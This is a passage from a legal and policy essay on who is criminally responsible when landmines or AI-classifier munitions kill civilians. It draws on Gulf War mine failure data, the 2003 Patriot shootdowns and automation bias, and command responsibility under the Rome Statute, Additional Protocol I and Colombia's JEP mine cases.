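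The learned test makes the largest difference, and it unexpectedly gives the commander a better excuse for using the more selective weapon. In versions (a) and (b), the commander chose a weapon that attacks heavy vehicles, and the bus was a heavy vehicle. The mine worked as its manual described, so the commander cannot blame it for choosing the wrong target. In version (c), the commander ordered an attack on armoured vehicles only. The bus lay outside that order, and it became a target because of a rule the classifier had learned from its training data, which the commander could not have read. How good the excuse is depends on what the commander could have learned about the classifier's mistakes before sending the weapon to the road.

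## What an authoriser can foresee

If a commander claims that nobody could have expected the classifier to mistake a bus for a troop carrier, an investigator can check this against test results, traffic counts and earlier accidents. People who accept autonomous weapons with limits on time, place and target depend on this kind of evidence, because they think the limits let a commander know enough to be held responsible for the result. Armies have decades of such evidence about mines, and much of it shows worse results than the official figures.

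### A thousand mines with timers

Under *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996*, no more than 10 per cent of anti-personnel mines with timers may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

Suppose an army scatters 1,000 mines that only just meet this standard. After 30 days, 100 of them have failed to self-destruct. The standard allows only one to still work on day 120, so the back-up must disable the other 99. In general, the share of mines whose timers fail, multiplied by the share of those that the back-up also fails to disable, must not exceed 0.001. If the timers were more reliable and left only ten mines after day 30, the back-up would need to disable nine of them.

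A commander who trusts these figures knows roughly how many mines will remain, but not which ones. In the three months between the two dates, up to 100 live mines could lie in a field that the timetable shows as nearly safe. The ceilings apply to how manufacturers design and build the mines, so a worse result in the field does not automatically violate the protocol. The ceilings do not cover the anti-vehicle mines on the valley road.

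### What clearance teams found in Kuwait

Critics of American mine policy cite *Military Operations* (2002), an audit by the GAO, the investigative arm of the US Congress. The Pentagon told the auditors that 99.99 per cent of its self-destructing mines destroyed themselves as intended, and that the back-up worked in more than 99.999 per cent. It based these rates on 14 years of proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines, none of which remained live afterwards.

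American forces used about 118,000 of these mines in the 1991 Gulf War. At the claimed rate, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. After the war, Kuwait hired an American company, Conventional Munitions Systems, to clear one of seven sectors of the battlefield. The company reported finding 1,977 American scatterable mines that had failed to self-destruct.

The Department of Defense called the company's data unreliable. Its best evidence was that the company had counted 746 duds of one artillery-fired anti-tank mine, the RAAM, although American forces had fired only 432. GAO could not explain the discrepancy. But even without the RAAMs, the company's count includes 1,231 failed mines, about a hundred times as many as the Pentagon's rate predicts for the whole war. GAO also pointed out that Kuwait paid the company by the area it cleared, so it had no financial reason to inflate the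 count. The Pentagon's own project manager had visited the site and considered the records accurate. The department offered no alternative figures.

The estimates are far apart when put on the same scale:

| Basis for the estimate | Mines failing to self-destruct, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Pentagon's claimed rate | 0.1 |
| Failed mines found in one Kuwaiti sector, as a share of all those used in the war | 17, or 10 without the RAAMs |
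| Army field manual, 1998 | 20 to 50 |
| Army study of RAAM duds, 2000 | More than 70 with short timers, more than 100 with long ones |
| Amended Protocol II's ceiling for anti-personnel mines | 100 |

The Kuwaiti rates are minimums, because nobody gave GAO the counts from the other sectors or from Iraq.

The field manual makes it hard to say that the failures in Kuwait were unforeseeable. One Army office claimed a failure rate of one in 10,000, but the Army's manual warned soldiers to expect 200 to 500 in 10,000. The manual came out after the war, but it shows that official estimates can differ by a factor of hundreds. How many failures a commander can foresee therefore depends on which document the unit receives.

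The count in Kuwait is also well within the protocol's 10 per cent, so mines that did much worse than the Pentagon claimed might still have met the first ceiling. It is harder to say whether they met the second, because the company did not record how many could still have worked as mines. Its staff treated them all as dangerous and said that some apparently exploded by themselves more than a year after the war, perhaps because of the desert heat. Human Rights Watch (2020) notes that a clearance team has to treat a mine that failed to self-destruct as live even if its battery is probably dead. The back-up makes the mine less likely to kill a passer-by but does little to make clearance quicker or cheaper.

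### Why the tests were too optimistic

Testing 67,000 mines without a failure is not enough to establish directly the failure rate of six in a million given in the Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy*. If the true rate were 45 in a million, a test of that size would still produce no failures about one time in 20. To establish six in a million with the same confidence, the department would have needed about 500,000 tests without a failure. It could have reached a low figure with fewer tests by multiplying the failure rates of the timer and the back-up, but this works only if the two fail independently.

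The conditions of the tests matter even more than their number. According to the field manuals that GAO reviewed, scatterable mines are less reliable on sand, snow, slopes, vegetation and hard surfaces. Between 5 and 15 per cent come to rest on their edges. In later tests of the Volcano system, 66 of 564 mines failed. Of the failures that GAO describes, only one was a dud that could still explode, and most of the others had never armed.

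An Army document warns that scatterable mines are unsuitable for blocking roads because they tend to malfunction on hard surfaces. If the valley road is paved, the commander who ordered version (b) of the weapon could have learned beforehand that the mines might not work as planned. The warning weakens any claim that the planners had carefully considered what the mines would do there, though it does not show that the mines would hit a bus.

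Self-destruct timers are also inexact. American scatterable mines start destroying themselves once 80 per cent of the set time has passed, so a four-hour mine may explode after three hours and 12 minutes. If the mines in version (b) worked the same way, the first would explode after about 58 of the 72 hours, on the third day. American bomb-disposal procedures also add a safety margin of half the longest setting, so a team waits 22 days before approaching failed Gator mines, whose longest setting is 15 days.

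### The missing maps

A commander who knows when mines will stop working still needs to know where they are. In the Gulf War, according to an Army report that GAO quotes, the Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions (the exact number is unknown) without reporting or recording them. American ground units later drove through Gator minefields they had not known existed. A Pentagon fact sheet called it "next to impossible to obtain" information on the mines' locations and timer settings and pass it on to ground commanders.

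Marines found that blowing sand buried mines that had landed on the surface and uncovered ones that had been underground. Even an accurate record of where and how soldiers had laid the mines could therefore be a poor guide to what someone would see a month later.

These failures happened in a well-equipped force whose own soldiers had strong reasons to want the maps. Some American commanders were reluctant to use mines at all where their troops might need to pass. An army that cannot give its own tank crews accurate information is much less likely to give it to villagers.

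The Pentagon also gave GAO no evidence that the mines had killed enemy soldiers, destroyed equipment or restricted enemy movements. A commander relying on the Gulf War to judge whether a planned minefield was proportionate would have had poor information about both the likely harm and the military advantage.

The mines photographed near Shiraz in March 2026 also raise the question of which vehicles would set them off. According to CBS News, the BLU-91/B responds when a large vehicle disturbs its magnetic field, but Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch warned that other kinds of vehicle might set it off too. The contractor in Kuwait had found 205 failed mines of this model, so whoever authorised the drop near Shiraz could have consulted a record of how the mines had performed before. But that record mostly concerns whether the mines stop working on time, while the risk to a family driving past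 on the first day depends on what sets them off.

### Two hundred civilian vehicles

The most important figure for a classifier is how often it mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. Suppose that 200 civilian vehicles use the valley road during the 72 hours, and that the classifier in version (c) has a 0.5 per cent chance of wrongly attacking each one, independently of the others. Both figures are invented, but a commander could do the same arithmetic with real ones.

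The expected number of wrongful attacks is 200 × 0.005, which is one. The chance that the munitions spare every civilian vehicle is 0.995 multiplied by itself 200 times, or about 37 per cent. The chance of at least one wrongful attack is therefore

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent.

Even a classifier that correctly identifies 99.5 per cent of civilian vehicles will probably attack at least one of them over three days on this road. There is about a 26 per cent chance that it will attack two or more.

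The share of strikes that are mistakes depends on how many real targets come. If two enemy troop carriers drive up the valley and the munitions recognise both, the expected number of strikes is three, including one on a civilian vehicle. About a third of the strikes would then be mistakes, even though the classifier misidentifies only one in every 200 civilian vehicles. If no enemy comes, every strike is a mistake. To judge whether the expected harm is excessive, a commander therefore needs to estimate the traffic and the likelihood of an enemy attack, as well as know the error rate.

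If the false alarm rate were one in a million, as Sauer considers, the chance of a wrongful attack on this road over the three days would be about one in 5,000, which most commanders would probably accept. But such a low rate is hard to prove, because testers would need about three million independent trials without a mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below one in a million. They would need only about 600 to show that it is below 0.5 per cent.

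Even the 0.5 per cent classifier may compare well with the older mines. A commander knows that a pressure fuze will fire under the first loaded bus that drives over it. The classifier would let nearly all buses pass, but the commander cannot tell in advance which one it will attack. More accurate weapons can therefore reduce the expected harm while making each remaining mistake harder to predict.

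### One program in every munition

The figure of 63 per cent depends on mistakes being independent. That is often a reasonable assumption for mechanical faults. If one mine's timer sticks, the timer in the next mine will probably still work. But every munition in version (c) runs the same classifier. If the classifier has learned to associate a certain roofline with troop carriers, every copy will mistake a bus with that roofline for a troop carrier.

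Suppose instead that the classifier is perfect in ordinary weather but mistakes every vehicle for a troop carrier in a rare dust haze, which covers one three-day deployment in 200. Averaged over many deployments, its error rate is still 0.5 per cent. The consequences are very different, assuming that no enemy comes and that the munitions do not run out:

| | Independent mistakes | Shared mistake in haze |
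|---|---|---|
| Expected wrongful attacks per deployment | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one wrongful attack | 63% | 0.5% |
| Wrongful attacks in the worst likely case | A few | 200 |
| Expected wrongful attacks if the weapon must stop after one strike | 0.63 | 0.005 |

If a mistake is shared, so that the system misjudges every target in a deployment or none, 199 deployments out of 200 go perfectly and commanders learn to trust the system. In the remaining one, it attacks everything on the road. Limiting the number of strikes does little about independent mistakes, but it removes almost all the danger from a shared one, as long as somebody checks the result before allowing another strike.

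Shared mistakes also undermine testing. If a system correctly recognises 600 vehicles in clear weather, its performance in haze is still unknown, and testing it on another 6,000 in clear weather would not help. The July 2026 draft of the set of elements called for tests in realistic and variable environments, and the ICRC urged states to keep that provision. Experience with scatterable mines supports testing in varied conditions, since the mines performed perfectly at the proving ground and much worse in the desert.

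Mines may also share faults. GAO thought this possible because, according to the Pentagon, all American mines since 1970 have used the same design for self-destruction and self-deactivation. The Army also suspended a whole production lot of one artillery-delivered mine after it failed a test. A shared fault in the timers leaves many mines live for too long, though each still needs a vehicle or person to set it off. But if munitions share a faulty classifier, the fault changes which vehicles are targets for all of them at once.

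A second sensor can help if it fails for different reasons than the first. Sauer suggests that an AI version of the German PARM mine might keep its old fibre-optic cable. An enemy who tricked the camera into identifying a minivan as a tank then could not make the mine fire, because the minivan would not press on the cable like a tank. This is a good safeguard for light vehicles, but it would protect a heavily loaded bus less well, because the bus's weight may be closer to a military vehicle's.

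### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

People who would reject all three versions of the valley road weapon might accept one in which an operator confirmed each strike. The American Patriot air-defence system is an example of how that can fail. Its software followed criteria that people had programmed into it, and its crews decided whether to fire. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot units successfully engaged ballistic missiles in nine of their 11 engagements and destroyed friendly aircraft in the other two, killing three airmen.

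The first was a British Tornado, returning to its base in Kuwait late on 22 March after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. These criteria were very broad, based on many such missiles from around the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

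Other safeguards failed on the same night. The Tornado's identification system, which should have answered an electronic query from the battery, had a fault the aircrew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted identification mode. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had a limited view of the airspace and could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery. They had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed, but the army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

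On 2 April a Patriot battery near Karbala mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. A command centre and, seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), each report made the operators more confident that they were all tracking the same hostile missile. The command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

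The operators treated the reports as independent evidence, but all of them came from Patriot units tracking the same aircraft. Three observers who are each wrong one time in 20 will all be wrong together only once in 8,000 if their errors are independent, but may all be wrong as often as one time in 20 if their errors share a cause. An officer supervising several AI munitions could likewise mistake four matching classifications of a bus for independent evidence.

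### Why the crews trusted the machine

After the shootdowns, the general in charge at Fort Bliss asked the Army Research Laboratory why Patriot operators seemed to have absolute trust in automation. Hawley describes the study that followed in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Researchers spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the official investigations, interviewing people who knew the system and watching crews train and operate it.

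Hawley uses the term "automation bias" for unwarranted reliance on a machine's output. An operator with this bias watches less carefully and tends to do what the machine recommends. Even when a person formally decides on each attack, that person may add very little to the machine's decision.

Hawley warns against putting too much of the blame on the operators, who had largely done what their training and the culture around Patriot had taught them. Patriot's designers had automated its functions without checking whether people could reasonably do the tasks left to them. Training consisted largely of drills, which made crews good at routines but not at recognising a false alarm. The Army also often placed inexperienced soldiers in key positions.

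The most important finding for an authoriser is that a series of earlier operational tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft and missiles. Engineers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and the warnings did not reach operator training or battle procedures. The institution could therefore foresee this kind of error, but many of the soldiers using the system could not. If a commander had asked the crew whether Patriot was reliable, their answer would have been confident but badly informed.

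In 2004 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended giving operators more awareness and control, and training them on confusing scenarios with surprises. This is sensible, but it would not have given the Tornado battery more than a minute to decide. An operator watching the valley road could take longer, because a bus moves slowly and waiting by mistake does less harm than letting a missile through. An operator who had to confirm each attack would probably do more good there than in air defence, if the operator could see the bus and was not responsible for too many munitions at once.

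### Who answered for the mistakes

A spokeswoman for US Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted over the F/A-18. White's father, an Air Force veteran, told the newspaper that he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

The British summary on the Tornado identifies eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria and the routing of aircraft, but does not mention discipline. It says the Patriot crew complied with the rules of engagement, but criticises those rules for failing to stop a friendly aircraft from being classified as a missile. At the inquest in October 2006, the coroner called the two deaths "entirely avoidable" (BBC News, *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'*, 2006). He found the crew inadequately trained and criticised the decision to put the battery so close to a busy flight path. He also referred to "glaring failures" (Irish Examiner,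 *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'*).

Neither investigation found that the deaths were impossible to prevent. The Tornado inquiry found many people who could each have prevented them. Someone chose the criteria, someone else wrote the rules, and others trained the crew or placed the battery. The people who fired had the least time and some of the worst information. This is different from a machine doing something no human could have predicted, but a family looking for someone to hold responsible may face much the same result.

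In a more recent case, investigators also judged the officer in command. On the night of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles in about a minute at two F/A-18s returning over the Red Sea. One missile missed, and the other destroyed an aircraft, whose two crew members ejected and survived. According to Air Force Times (2025), the investigation found that the captain had "low situational awareness", and that rushed training and failed equipment had contributed. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the captain's team had "multiple data points" indicating that the aircraft were friendly.

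Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found the decision to fire neither "reasonable" nor "prudent" on the information available. People who rely on existing law want investigators to make this kind of judgment. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) says that the Navy took appropriate accountability actions, but it describes none for the *Gettysburg*. The captain left after a standard two-year tour, and the redacted report does not say whether the Navy removed him for cause.

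The *Gettysburg* case shows that investigators can reconstruct what a commander knew, even for a decision that took about a minute, if the evidence survives. It is not a clear example of automation bias, because the captain failed to use information that pointed to friendly aircraft. The commander in the valley had much longer to think than the captain did, and so would have a weaker excuse for not asking about the tests.

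### Which limits carry over

A time limit reduces the risk from AI munitions in much the same way as it does for mines. If the commander cuts the deployment from 72 hours to 24, about 67 civilian vehicles will pass instead of 200. Assuming mistakes are independent, the chance of a wrongful attack falls from 63 per cent to about 29 per cent. The munitions should still have a back-up that does not depend on the software, such as a battery that runs out, because the record in Kuwait shows the danger of relying on a timer alone.

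Limits on area can also be applied to autonomous weapons, but the Gator missions show that a limit the army does not record is of little use to anyone else. For munitions that share a classifier, a limit on the number of strikes is probably the most valuable.

The percentages in Amended Protocol II limit how many mines may outlast their allotted time, but not how many of the vehicles or people that set off a mine may be civilian, so they provide no standard for reliable target choice. A timer is also comparatively easy to test because it has to do the same thing everywhere, even though sand and heat affect it. A classifier's error rate depends on which vehicles come, the weather and whether the enemy is trying to deceive it, so a rate measured on one road may be badly wrong on another.

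Limits therefore let an authoriser foresee roughly how much harm is possible, but only good tests under similar conditions can show how likely it is. If ten civilian vehicles used the valley road, a commander using the classifier with the 0.5 per cent error rate would face about a 5 per cent chance of a wrongful attack. With 200 vehicles, a commander who had both the traffic count and the test results would know that a wrongful attack was more likely than not, and could not call the destruction of a bus unforeseeable. A commander who never received the results could truthfully say that the attack was a surprise. Whether that would be a defence depends on why the results never arrived and on how criminal law defines knowledge and recklessness.

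## Whether criminal law reaches the authoriser

Whether the commander can plead ignorance of the classifier's test results depends on the charge. Prosecutors could rely on command responsibility for a subordinate's crime, or on direct liability, which treats the commander's own order as the crime. Command responsibility requires less proof of what the commander knew, but the court must first find that a subordinate committed a crime.

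### Guilt for a subordinate's crime

Additional Protocol I sets out the doctrine of command responsibility in two articles. Article 87 obliges states to make their commanders prevent breaches by their troops and take action against those responsible. Under Article 86, superiors are liable for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or had information that should have alerted them to it, and did not take all feasible measures to prevent or repress it.

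The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), has a similar rule in Article 28. It applies only if troops under a commander's effective control committed a crime because the commander failed to control them properly. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to stop the crime or report it for prosecution, despite knowing about it or being in circumstances where they should have known.

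"Should have known" is a low standard. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) point out in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it allows a court to convict a commander for negligence, which would not be enough to convict the soldier who committed the crime.

The best-known modern case is Jean-Pierre Bemba's. Bemba, a Congolese militia leader, sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002 to help its president fight off a rebellion, and his troops murdered, raped and looted there. Bemba stayed mostly in Congo, and the prosecution did not need to show that he had ordered the crimes. The ICC's trial judges convicted him in 2016 for failing to stop or punish them and sentenced him to 18 years. In 2018 the appeal judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The majority found that the trial judges had wrongly assessed the measures he took,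 partly because they had given too little weight to the difficulty of commanding troops in another country from a distance.

Colombian judges relied on the same idea in August 2026, when they charged 27 former guerrillas with crimes against humanity. According to Justice Info's *27 ex-guerrillas charged with crimes against humanity in Colombia*, Judge Julieta Lemaitre said that the commanders' failure to control their troops also made them criminally responsible. In both cases, human subordinates had committed the crimes, but there may be no such subordinate on the valley road.

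### Why a weapon is not a subordinate

Some lawyers have compared AI weapons to subordinates, though the comparison would be odd for a landmine's pressure plate. Bo and colleagues describe a view on which commanders relate to an autonomous weapon much as they do to human soldiers, and so could be guilty of failing to prevent its crimes. In *Mind the Gap* (2015), Human Rights Watch accepted that command responsibility could apply because of this resemblance, but expected most commanders to escape liability.

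The comparison between an autonomous weapon and a subordinate fails at the first element, the underlying crime. A killing is a war crime only if whoever did it had the required state of mind. A classifier has no intentions, so the weapon has committed no crime that the commander could have failed to prevent. The duty to punish makes no sense either, since a weapon cannot be tried. The Rome Statute applies only to natural persons, and the 2019 guiding principles warn against treating the technology as if it were human.

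Other proposals focus on control. In a 2020 article on autonomous cyber weapons, which Bo and colleagues discuss, Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that a commander keeps effective control over such a weapon by monitoring it in real time and being able to change its instructions or abort the mission. They also expect commanders to keep up with the technology, so a commander who knew of a software update that would make the weapon more accurate, and did not install it, could be negligent.

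The duty to install the update is sensible, but the test of control could perversely punish a more careful commander and spare one who gave up control. In version (c) of the valley road case, a commander who watched the munitions through a data link would have effective control and might be liable, whereas one who released the same munitions without a link would not have effective control.

A legislature could avoid this problem by dropping the analogy with command responsibility and making it an offence to supervise a weapon negligently, whether or not anyone else had committed a crime. This would make commanders directly liable for their own carelessness, a new form of liability that would need its own justification. Courts accept a low standard of knowledge in command responsibility because someone else has already committed murder or rape and the commander was in a position to stop it.

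### The crime of attacking civilians

The most obvious direct charge over the bus is the war crime of attacking civilians. A related crime covers attacks on lawful targets by someone who knows that they will cause excessive civilian harm. The two treaties define these crimes differently:

| | Additional Protocol I | Rome Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Result of an attack on civilians | Must cause death or serious injury | No result required |
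| State of mind | "Wilfully" | "Intentionally" |
| Recklessness | Enough, according to the ICRC's commentary | Probably not enough |
| Incidental harm the attacker must know of | "Excessive" | "Clearly excessive" |

Under the Rome Statute, a commander who deliberately sends a munition after a bus full of civilians is guilty even if it misses. Under Additional Protocol I, the prosecutor must also prove that the attack caused deaths or serious injuries. Bo and colleagues think this could be difficult with an autonomous weapon, because nobody may be able to explain how it reached its decision. On the valley road, the prosecutor could easily show that the munition killed the passengers, but would find it harder to connect the classifier's mistake to anything the commander knew.

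Neither treaty makes it a crime merely to neglect precautions. If the commander could have closed the road and did not, that may violate IHL, but in a criminal trial it is only evidence of what the commander intended.

Neither treaty defines a separate crime of indiscriminate attack based on the rule of distinction. Courts and scholars use the term for attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, that use a weapon unable to distinguish civilian objects from military ones, or that are launched without the necessary precautions, especially when the attacker has not sought precise information about the target. A prosecutor could describe pressure-fuzed mines on an open road in all these ways, but would still have to fit the case into one of the defined crimes, including its required state of mind.

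### Whether recklessness is enough

Criminal lawyers distinguish several states of mind. A commander who wants the bus destroyed has direct intent. One who does not want this but is practically certain it will happen has indirect intent. A reckless commander sees a real risk to the bus and takes it without justification. Many European legal systems have a related concept, *dolus eventualis*, for someone who foresees a harmful result and accepts it. A negligent commander does not notice a risk that a careful officer would have noticed.

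Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, people are guilty only if they mean to cause a result or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The word "will" seems to exclude someone who thinks only that the result may occur. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that the ICC confirmed this strict reading in the case of Germain Katanga, another Congolese militia leader. This is not completely settled for attacks on civilians, because scholars disagree about whether "intentionally" in the definition of that crime means the same as "intent and knowledge" in Article 30.

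"Wilfully" in Additional Protocol I is broader than the Rome Statute's standard. According to the ICRC's commentary, it covers someone who is not certain of a result but accepts that it may happen; ordinary negligence is not enough. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia interpreted the crime in the same way. A reckless commander might therefore be guilty under Additional Protocol I but not under the Rome Statute.

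Jens David Ohlin, a legal scholar whose work Bo and colleagues cite, warned in 2013 against interpreting the crime of attacking civilians to include recklessness. A pilot who bombs a bridge usually knows someone might be crossing it. If accepting that risk amounted to attacking civilians, many lawful attacks would become war crimes, and the rule of proportionality would be largely redundant. Ohlin preferred a separate, less serious crime of recklessly attacking civilians.

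This is a good reason not to stretch the existing crime to cover every foreseen risk to bystanders, but it is less persuasive when the doubt is about the target itself. The pilot knows that the bridge is a military objective, whereas the munition in version (c) targets the bus itself. A court could hold that recklessness about what the weapon will target is enough for the crime, without applying the same rule to incidental harm. Whether that would help with versions (a) and (b) depends on the old question of what a mine's target is, since a defence lawyer would say that the mines were aimed at the road.

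*Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), by Marta Bo, examines whether a lower standard, *dolus eventualis*, would reach people who work with autonomous weapons. According to the Asser Institute's summary of the article, *New publication autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*, this standard could still be insufficient in most cases, because automation changes what those people perceive and understand. The Patriot crews are an example of the problem, because they had learned to trust their system and people cannot accept a risk they do not notice.

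The argument is stronger for operators than for authorisers, who usually have time to ask for test results. A commander who told the staff not to send the results would have even less excuse. Courts in some countries treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though Article 30 of the Rome Statute contains no such rule.

Bo and colleagues point out that commanders cannot check everything themselves and may assume that others have tested a weapon in good faith. If the manual said the classifier was safe on open roads, a commander who relied on it was probably not reckless. The decision to approve the manual might then deserve more attention than the order to deploy.

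*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) is a reply to a 2023 article in which the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller defended autonomous weapons. Bo rejects the idea that gaps in accountability for mistakes in war are inevitable, whether or not AI causes the mistakes. Some of the gap described here does come from states' choices. They could have written "may occur" into Article 30 but did not, and they can still use a lower standard in their own criminal codes.

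Those national codes matter because the United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the ICC. Some countries punish certain war crimes committed through negligence, while others deal with careless commanders through military discipline. A soldier who has complied with IHL is normally immune from prosecution for killing in an international war. A national prosecutor would therefore first have to show that the attack on the bus broke IHL, not just that it was a terrible mistake.

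### What the mine treaties punish

The penal clauses in the two main mine treaties work quite differently. Article 14 of Amended Protocol II requires states to punish people who break the protocol and "wilfully" kill or seriously injure civilians. The duty to punish therefore depends on both a breach of the rules on mines and the kind of mental state required for a war crime. An officer who fails to record a minefield has broken the protocol, but the clause does not require a criminal penalty unless the officer also wilfully killed or seriously injured civilians. The protocol does not define "wilfully". If the word means the same as in Additional Protocol I, the clause could cover a reckless officer.

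Article 9 of the Mine Ban Convention requires member states to impose criminal penalties for any activity the convention prohibits, including the use of anti-personnel mines. An officer's order to lay them itself breaks the ban, so a prosecutor need not prove what the officer expected to happen to civilians.

Mine law's most useful lesson on individual responsibility probably comes from comparing its two kinds of penal clause. In 1996 states tried to punish the misuse of mines and had to include a state of mind that prosecutors find hard to prove. A year later they banned anti-personnel mines for states that joined the new treaty, which made the offence much simpler. The December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons contained neither kind of clause.

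Both mine treaties leave prosecution to states, which have to pass the necessary laws and be willing to use them. Neither treaty creates an international court to try offenders.

### Colombia's mine cases

Colombia has used such laws. During its civil war, FARC guerrillas laid many anti-personnel mines. The 2016 peace agreement created a tribunal to try the worst crimes, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, known by its Spanish initials, JEP. The tribunal offers alternatives to prison to those who confess and make reparations to victims.

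In February 2023 the JEP's judges attributed a long list of crimes to ten former regional commanders in south-west Colombia, according to Justice Info's *Transitional Justice*. The Rio Times reports that the charges included the use of anti-personnel mines. In July 2023 the judges brought similar charges over crimes in three municipalities near the border with Ecuador. JEP (2023) named 15 former FARC members, most of them commanders, and counted 153 incidents with 279 victims of mines and explosive remnants between 2002 and 2015. The war crimes in that case include using and producing anti-personnel mines, but each of the 15 must answer according to their own role, so not all of them necessarily face the mine charge.

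These charges were against people who had made policy. The FARC's commanders used plans, circulars, booklets and spoken orders to control the area, and their policy included laying mines to attack the enemy, protect strategic places and control the population. The judges treated the resulting deaths and injuries as a pattern and did not need to establish which commander had intended to harm each of the 279 people.

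The JEP also had the kind of evidence that Ethiopia lacked in its claims against Eritrea, because the former fighters had a strong incentive to talk. Astrálaga Cediel's *Colombia, Special Jurisdiction for Peace, Crimes against the Environment in Cauca* reproduces parts of the February ruling in which the fighters describe planting many mines on the high plateaus and admit to laying them at a lake sacred to indigenous people. An army that has not lost a war or made peace is unlikely to offer its officers the same incentive.

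The judges were divided on the mine charge. The Rome Statute contains no crime of using anti-personnel mines, so the majority relied on a test from the Yugoslavia tribunal's *Tadić* case. Under that test, a violation is a war crime if it breaches a binding rule of IHL, is serious, and makes the person who committed it criminally responsible. Abello Jiménez (2023) explains in *Crímenes de guerra no previstos en el Estatuto de Roma* that the majority found a prohibition in the mine treaties and the individual penalty in Article 367A of Colombia's penal code, which implements the Mine Ban Convention.

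Judge Lemaitre dissented, arguing that a penalty in national law could not turn the use of mines into an international crime, and that the Mine Ban Convention was not a criminal treaty. In her view, the judges could have applied the Rome Statute to mines laid against civilians, or used indiscriminately with harm to civilians. But the ruling did not date all the incidents, so nobody could tell whether the prohibition was in force at the time. It also did not establish what particular minefields were for.

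Judge Lily Rueda objected that the charge covered events that happened before mine use was a crime. She also thought the majority should have explained how a convention addressed to states could bind an armed group. According to Abello Jiménez, the judges still approved the July decision unanimously, including its mine charge.

The dissenters were right that dates matter, because a commander can fairly be punished for breaking a ban only if it applied when the mines were laid. Their objection does not count against a penal rule that a legislature adopts beforehand, as the Mine Ban Convention calls for.

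The JEP has been slow to move from charges to sentences. Its first sentence, in September 2025, punished the FARC's last leadership for kidnapping. The sanction included eight years of work on projects such as mine action (JEP, 2025), so mines featured in the sentence as part of the remedy. The third sentence, on 13 November 2026, concerned killings by five former soldiers, according to El Espectador's *JEP emite tercera sentencia* (2026). Abelardo de la Espriella, who became president in August 2026, had said he wanted to dismantle the tribunal.

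Colombia's ordinary courts have also convicted a former FARC member, Wilfrido Vallejo Mindiola, of making and supplying anti-personnel mines. The conviction became final in 2026, according to a notice from the national prosecutor's office, Fiscalía's *En firme condena contra integrante de las extintas Farc* (2026). He was involved in producing and storing the mines, a very different role from that of a commander who decides where to use them.

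### The commander in the valley

For the valley road case, assume that the war is between two states and that both treaties apply. The outcome of a direct charge against the commander then depends mainly on what the commander knew and wanted:

| The commander | Rome Statute | Additional Protocol I |
|---|---|---|
| wanted to destroy the bus | Guilty | Guilty |
| was practically certain that the weapon would destroy it | Guilty, unless the deaths count as incidental and not clearly excessive | Guilty, unless the deaths count as incidental and not excessive |
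| knew of a serious, unjustified risk | Probably not guilty | Possibly guilty |
| did not know of the risk but should have | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| had made reasonable checks | Not guilty | Not guilty |

If the commander wanted to kill the passengers, the type of weapon makes no legal difference, though it may affect the evidence. In versions (a) and (b), the commander could claim that the mines were for tanks. In version (c), a commander who had read that the classifier misclassified a certain model of bus as a troop carrier could choose a road where that bus ran and then blame the software. The test report would be the most important exhibit if the prosecutor could show that the commander had read it.

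The weapon matters more when the commander did not want to hit the bus but knew it was coming. Suppose the bus runs every morning and the road stays open. A pressure fuze will fire under a loaded bus, so in version (a) the commander can be practically certain that passengers will die. The defence would say that the mines were directed at an armoured column and the deaths were incidental. A court would then have to weigh the deaths against the military advantage. If intelligence reports showed that the enemy had no vehicles within 100 kilometres, the advantage would be slight, and the judges might even infer that civilians were the real target.

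The analysis is the same for version (b), whose timer matters only afterwards. If a leftover mine from version (a) kills a farmer in year five, the commander may have known that such a death was possible but could hardly have been certain of it. That is probably not a crime under the Rome Statute. In version (b) the timer would normally have prevented the death, and choosing mines with timers would be good evidence that the commander took the risk seriously.

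In version (c), the weapon's greater selectivity may make it easier for a commander to escape conviction. The 63 per cent chance of a wrongful attack in the example with 200 civilian vehicles is alarming but falls short of practical certainty. At the same error rate, about 920 civilian vehicles would have to use the road before the chance reached 99 per cent. A commander who knew of the 63 per cent risk and went ahead without a barrier would clearly be reckless, and the two treaties may therefore treat that commander differently.

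A commander who never saw the test results could be negligent at most. Under both treaties, ignorance of the risk is a defence to a charge of attacking civilians, even if a better officer would have asked about it. Military discipline or national law might still apply.

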